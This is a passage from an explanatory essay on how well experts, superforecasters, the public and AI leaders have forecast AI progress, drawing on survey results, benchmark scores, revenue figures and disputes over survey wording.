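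Hanson had asked only people with at least 20 years in their field, and in the 2016 survey the answers of more experienced respondents also implied a much longer wait.

| Time in the field | Respondents | Median years to human level, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years | 69 | 24 |
| At least 10 years | 38 | 86 |
| At least 20 years | 8 | 142 |

AI Impacts suggests two explanations. Progress may have sped up, so that newer researchers have seen only the fast part, or newer researchers may overrate the advances they have witnessed. To illustrate the first explanation, suppose a field covers twice as much distance in each decade as in the one before, and has covered 5% of the distance to human level in two decades. It would reach human level in about 39 more years, but the formula gives 380 years for someone who has watched for all 20 years and about 240 for a colleague who joined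 five years ago. Acceleration at that rate would explain some of the sixfold gap between old and new researchers in the survey, but far from all of it. Chance may also have contributed, since the most experienced group had only eight people.

### What the method assumes

The result also depends heavily on the assumption that progress continues at a constant speed. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating, and if that continued, human-level AI would arrive sooner than the formula implies. Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% implied that human-level language processing was about 80 years away, which is hard to defend after the language models of the 2020s.

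Constant speed is also hard to reconcile with the growth of computing power. Suppose the computing power available to AI researchers grew a thousandfold in the 20 years that covered 5% of the distance. The remaining 95% would take 19 more such periods, and if each brought the same growth, computing power would rise by a factor of 10^57, which no foreseeable computers could provide. Either the last part of the distance requires less growth in computing power than the first, or future progress will have to come with much slower growth, in which case the formula could be too optimistic.

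The expert also has to know how far away human-level ability is. When the answers are small percentages, slight differences change the estimate a lot. An answer of 4% implies 480 more years and an answer of 6% implies 313, and few people can judge the distance finely enough to choose between them.

Finally, combining the answers requires an assumption about how progress in subfields relates to human-level AI. AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. If every subfield had to reach it, the date would depend on the slowest, and Hall's answer alone would imply a wait of almost two thousand years. Separate estimates would be a poor guide to overall progress if a single method advanced many subfields at once, as language models have done. Hanson asked people to judge each field as they had conceived it twenty years earlier, because experts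 who look back can define new areas around whatever succeeded.

### The conflict with direct forecasts

When researchers asked experts directly for a date, the answers were far earlier than Hanson's method implied. Grace (2015), in *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?*, noted that human-level AI was apparently thirty or forty years away, although most subfields had covered only 5–10% of the distance in the previous twenty years.

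Katja Grace, who runs the AI Impacts surveys, offered several explanations. Hanson's sample was small and might have come from slow subfields, and his conversational approach might have led people to agree with him. Direct questions may also produce optimistic answers, because people tend to underestimate how long their own projects will take, while a question about the past makes them consider the record. Or experts may have expected a few fast subfields to produce human-level AI on their own. She also acknowledged that people might be unable to answer either question meaningfully.

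There was much less conflict in the 2016 survey. The median answer to a direct question was 40 years, or 2056, which is also the year the fractional-progress answers implied. Hanson's choice of veterans therefore probably explains much of the original gap. The exact match may be luck, since other direct questions in the survey gave less consistent dates. It is also slightly odd, because most respondents thought progress in their area was speeding up, so they should have expected human-level AI earlier than a constant pace would imply.

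### How researchers' dates have moved

AI Impacts has repeated its survey three times. The Hungarian news site Portfolio reports in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that the fourth round took place in December 2024 and its results were published in September 2026. In each round, respondents were asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years away |
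|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

(The 2016 date is five years later than the 2056 above because AI Impacts calculates its headline dates by combining everyone's answers into one probability curve. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both fitting a curve to each person's answers and combining those curves require judgement.)

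All three later rounds moved the date earlier. This suggests that researchers had been underestimating the pace of progress, because if the early forecasts had been right on average, the date should have moved later about as often as earlier. But different people answered each time, and no one yet knows which date is most accurate. In 2024 AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses, had a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 answers. It thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where it gets names.

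### Forecasts of benchmark scores

Forecasts of AI systems' test scores next year can be checked much sooner than forecasts for 2042. The Forecasting Research Institute collects these short-term forecasts in monthly surveys of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with outstanding records at predicting world events. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project.

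In a survey at the end of 2025, the panel's median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% shortly after the survey closed. According to a note under the article, that was 5 problems out of 15, when the previous best models had each solved one. With so few problems, the 95% interval runs from about 12% to 62%. The experts were clearly too cautious about the score, but the test can't measure precisely how far AI had advanced.

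Benjamin Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, scored his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) gives the LiveCodeBench Pro score at the end of 2025 as 53%, compared with the institute's "at least 33%". He had forecast 23% for the end of 2026, well above the panel's average.

Todd had also expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, again more than most panellists expected. AI passed that score a year early, reaching 40% by the end of 2025, and scored 94% by September 2026. Epoch AI's corrections to the benchmark in June 2026 may explain part of the rise from 40% to 94%.

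The panel's forecasts for METR's 80% time horizon are easier to compare with a trend. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey that began on 20 April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May (in April, according to Todd), METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two more than seven months before the end of the year.

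Forecasters' misses on mathematics, programming and METR's tasks are related, because the same few models raised the scores in all three. One unusually good year for AI would therefore make forecasters miss on all of them.

### Who was too slow

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. The leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. He suggests that someone who took what those leaders predicted for the next six months and expected it in six to 18 months would have done well.

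His ranking of experts above superforecasters may not hold in general. For METR's horizon, the superforecasters expected slightly more progress than the experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared the two groups' 2022 forecasts on 38 questions about AI and other risks and found them about equally accurate overall. Both groups were badly wrong on some AI questions. According to posts by the Forecasting Research Institute (2025), superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

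Outside benchmarks, the clearest misses are in revenue forecasts. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027*, one of the most aggressive scenarios, put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. In most other respects, according to Todd, events moved at 70–90% of that scenario's speed, so a year of the scenario took 13 to 17 months. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the *AI 2027* team, moved the team's own forecasts only slightly earlier.

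Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. People can therefore underestimate how fast AI's abilities improve and still be right about its economic effects.

### Forecasts that were about right or too fast

A different group of forecasters predicted benchmark results much more accurately. At the end of 2024, 421 people, mostly followers of the newsletter AI Digest, predicted the best results AI systems would achieve in 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with what happened.

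| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human expert = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after OpenAI's o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

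The forecasters who answered this survey expected faster progress than most people do, and half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030. Those who expected this to happen later forecast short-term benchmark results about as accurately as those who expected it sooner.

The median forecast overestimated progress only on SWE-bench Verified. Faulty tests, which OpenAI's audit later found, may partly explain the miss. Epoch AI's writer doubted that faulty tasks explained it, because 87% of the tasks had each been solved by at least one model, though memorised solutions could have raised that figure.

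Another group was much too optimistic about FrontierMath in the same year. In Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), the median forecast from 15 forecasters was 65.7%, and the middle half of forecasts fell between 52% and 78.5%. The actual best score was 40.7%.

The surveys of AI researchers have a mixed record too. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, checked the 2016 AI Impacts forecasts for 32 specific abilities. By 2023 the researchers' forecasts had proved too slow for six abilities and too fast for six others. For example, the researchers had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players at the video game Angry Birds by then, but it hadn't.

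When AI Impacts asked about the same abilities in summer 2022, the researchers' predictions were much less accurate. Nine of the abilities arrived earlier than they predicted and none arrived later. They expected AI to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker by 2027, although an AI had already met the judges' standard in 2019. Three months after the survey, ChatGPT showed five of the abilities they had predicted were four to ten years away.

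Public figures, by contrast, often overestimate the pace. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 prominent predictions, five of which had come due by September 2026. Four failed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fifth, the olympiad gold medal that the superforecasters had given a low chance, came true.

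A count of settled predictions can make optimists look worse than they are. A list of the most prominent predictions will include bold ones, and those with early dates come due first. Anyone can check a prediction that AI will surpass people by 2025 once that year ends, but a prediction that it won't happen before 2040 could be far too slow and nobody could prove it until AI surpasses people.

Forecast dates can also move later. On Metaculus, the expected date for an easier version of general AI started at 2055 and fell to 2033 after GPT-3. By Alexander's account, forecasters then pushed it back about 15 years for no clear reason, before it fell again in April 2022, when Google described its PaLM model. While the date was moving later, anyone who used it to judge the pace of AI would have thought that progress had reversed.

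### Why forecasters were wrong

Exponential growth bias is a common explanation for forecasts of slow progress. When people extrapolate by intuition, they tend to expect a quantity that grows by a constant factor to grow by something closer to a constant amount. In *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), the psychologists William Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to continue exponential number series and graphs. It was not unusual for two thirds of them to give estimates below a tenth of the correct value. Neither instructions about exponential growth nor everyday experience with it improved their estimates.

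Those experiments didn't involve AI, and the evidence that the same bias explains AI forecasts is mixed. The superforecasters' two medians for METR's 80% horizon fit it well. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours by the end of 2026 is a gain of about 2.9 hours a year, and at a constant gain, the horizon would reach eight hours in the summer of 2028. The median superforecaster did in fact give 2028 for eight hours. But the median expert gave 2030, which is later than even a constant gain would imply, so some experts must have expected a slowdown or had other doubts. (The medians also come from separate questions, so they needn't reflect any one person's reasoning.)

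The revenue forecasts are evidence against growth bias. Many of the 421 forecasters wrote that they had multiplied revenue by two or three, which is exponential reasoning. Tripling the correct figure for the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, gives $19.2 billion. Revenue grew 4.8-fold, so their main mistake was choosing too small a factor.

Todd blames his early misses mostly on a different assumption. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The panel's METR forecasts suggest others did something similar. The predicted rise from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between 20 April and the end of December means doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's long-run rate since 2019. Doubling every four months would have given about 6.4 hours, and Todd, who had changed his approach by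 then, predicted 6. Expecting the old trend to return was reasonable, because fast periods sometimes end.

Todd also admits that he used to treat a rise from 2% to 4% as similar in size to one from 10% to 12%, when in log-odds it is nearly as large as one from 10% to 20%. Experts forecasting LiveCodeBench Pro scores may have made the same mistake. The best models had solved one problem in 15, or about 7%, and the median expert forecast 14% for 2026, a gain of 0.82 in log-odds in about a year. At that rate AI would reach about 81% by the end of 2030, but the median expert forecast 33%, as though the score would keep rising by a few points a year. The experts may instead have expected the problems to get harder, because the benchmark's organisers regularly replace them.

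Some forecasters didn't know how good AI already was, most clearly the researchers who forecast 2027 for poker. For the revenue question, the survey's organisers supplied an August 2024 figure for OpenAI, so the forecasters started from $4.7 billion instead of $6.4 billion.

Researchers may also give a number of years that merely sounds reasonable. If people always think of a hard task as ten years away, they will say 2026 in 2016 and 2032 in 2022. Alexander found that the typical expected date for an ability was three years later in the 2022 survey than in the 2016 survey, about half the shift that would have occurred if everyone had repeated the same number of years. This could explain why the 2016 group looked so accurate and the 2022 group so inaccurate, even if neither had much insight.

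Julian Schrittwieser, an AI researcher at Anthropic, argues in his blog post *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* (2025) that everyday use also misleads people. He writes that they compare two successive models in conversation, notice little difference and conclude that AI has reached a plateau. This is plausible, because someone who asks 20 easy questions a week would see, on average, one wrong answer a week from a model that is right 95% of the time and two in five weeks from one that is right 98% of the time. That person could easily miss the change. Schrittwieser doesn't report an experiment that tests this explanation.

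### How the wording changes the answer

Small changes in a question can shift the expected date by more than most of these errors. In each of its surveys, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. It first asked others about particular jobs, then asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

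| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

A machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, so it is hard to see why the date for every occupation should be decades later. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Thinking about specific jobs first may have reminded people of difficulties that the abstract question didn't bring to mind. The wording made a bigger difference in 2024 than eight years of AI progress had made to the date for every task.

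Answers also depend on how a survey defines the goal. In a Cybernews survey of 103 researchers in October 2026, 22.3% said that artificial general intelligence already existed, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The survey defined it as a system that matches a well-educated person at a wide range of intellectual tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute asked when most of its panel would agree that a system existed that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at a limited cost. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening this century, and the median expected year, assuming it does, was 2050. The samples also differed, and the Cybernews one was small, but the definitions alone could explain much of the gap.

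Questions about mathematics have the same problem. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a major unsolved problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that those experts disagreed widely, with a quarter of them at about 81% or higher and another quarter at about 30% or lower. OpenAI claimed in September 2026 that its AI had solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians haven't yet formally validated the solution, but if it holds up, the 2054 median was far too late.

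### The dispute over slow, moderate and rapid progress

In its first survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, similar to those Karger and colleagues used. Even the slow scenario includes robots that can load a dishwasher in some homes.

*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the survey gave the panel no option for very little progress. It argues that the slow scenario still involved a lot of progress, and that labelling it "slow" could lead people to treat it as the minimum and raise their expectations. One of the report's authors replied that respondents picked the scenario that matched best, so the slow option also covered anything slower, and added that some people thought AI had already reached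 the slow scenario. The critic answered that researchers need to compare at least two versions of the question to learn how much the labels influence people.

That seems right, and it applies to both sides. Without a second version, nobody can tell whether the options raised the panel's answers.

The other objection was more damaging. The institute had asked what percentage of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, but it presented the average answers as probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. The expected share of panellists choosing a scenario isn't the same as the probability of that scenario. A forecaster who is certain that 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario answers 23%, and expects panellists to disagree about what to call the outcome. Another forecaster might give the same answer because they are unsure how fast AI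 will progress and think there is a 23% chance that everybody will choose the rapid scenario.

The report's author defended the format because it lets the institute reward accurate forecasts without defining progress exactly. But the institute later withdrew the wording that presented 23% as a probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario, though some people still quote the figure as a probability.

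### What the public thinks

The best recent evidence on public expectations comes from the same panel. In April and May 2026, the institute asked when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The public's expectations have also changed less. In summer 2025 and again nine months later, the institute asked panellists to rate AI's expected impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where credit cards are a 7 and electricity is an 8. Among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, but only from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public.

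Both questions are about the future, so they don't show how fast people think AI has improved so far. Someone might answer 2037 because recent models seem no better than older ones, or because they expect regulation or a shortage of money to slow AI down. Most members of the public also probably haven't heard of METR's measure.

Polls that directly ask how much AI has improved over the past year are hard to find. A question about whether AI is developing too fast would mix people's sense of its speed with their worries about the consequences. The share of people who name technology as the country's most important problem is also a poor measure of how fast they think AI is improving, because someone can think it is improving quickly and still worry more about prices or health care. In 2025, only about 0.6% of Americans named computers or technological advances, compared with the 2% that Epoch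 AI's forecasters had expected.

In a more useful poll, researchers would describe ten tasks and ask respondents how many the best AI system could do a year ago and how many the best one can do now. The difference between the two answers would be the perceived rate of progress over the year, and they could check it by giving both systems the tasks.
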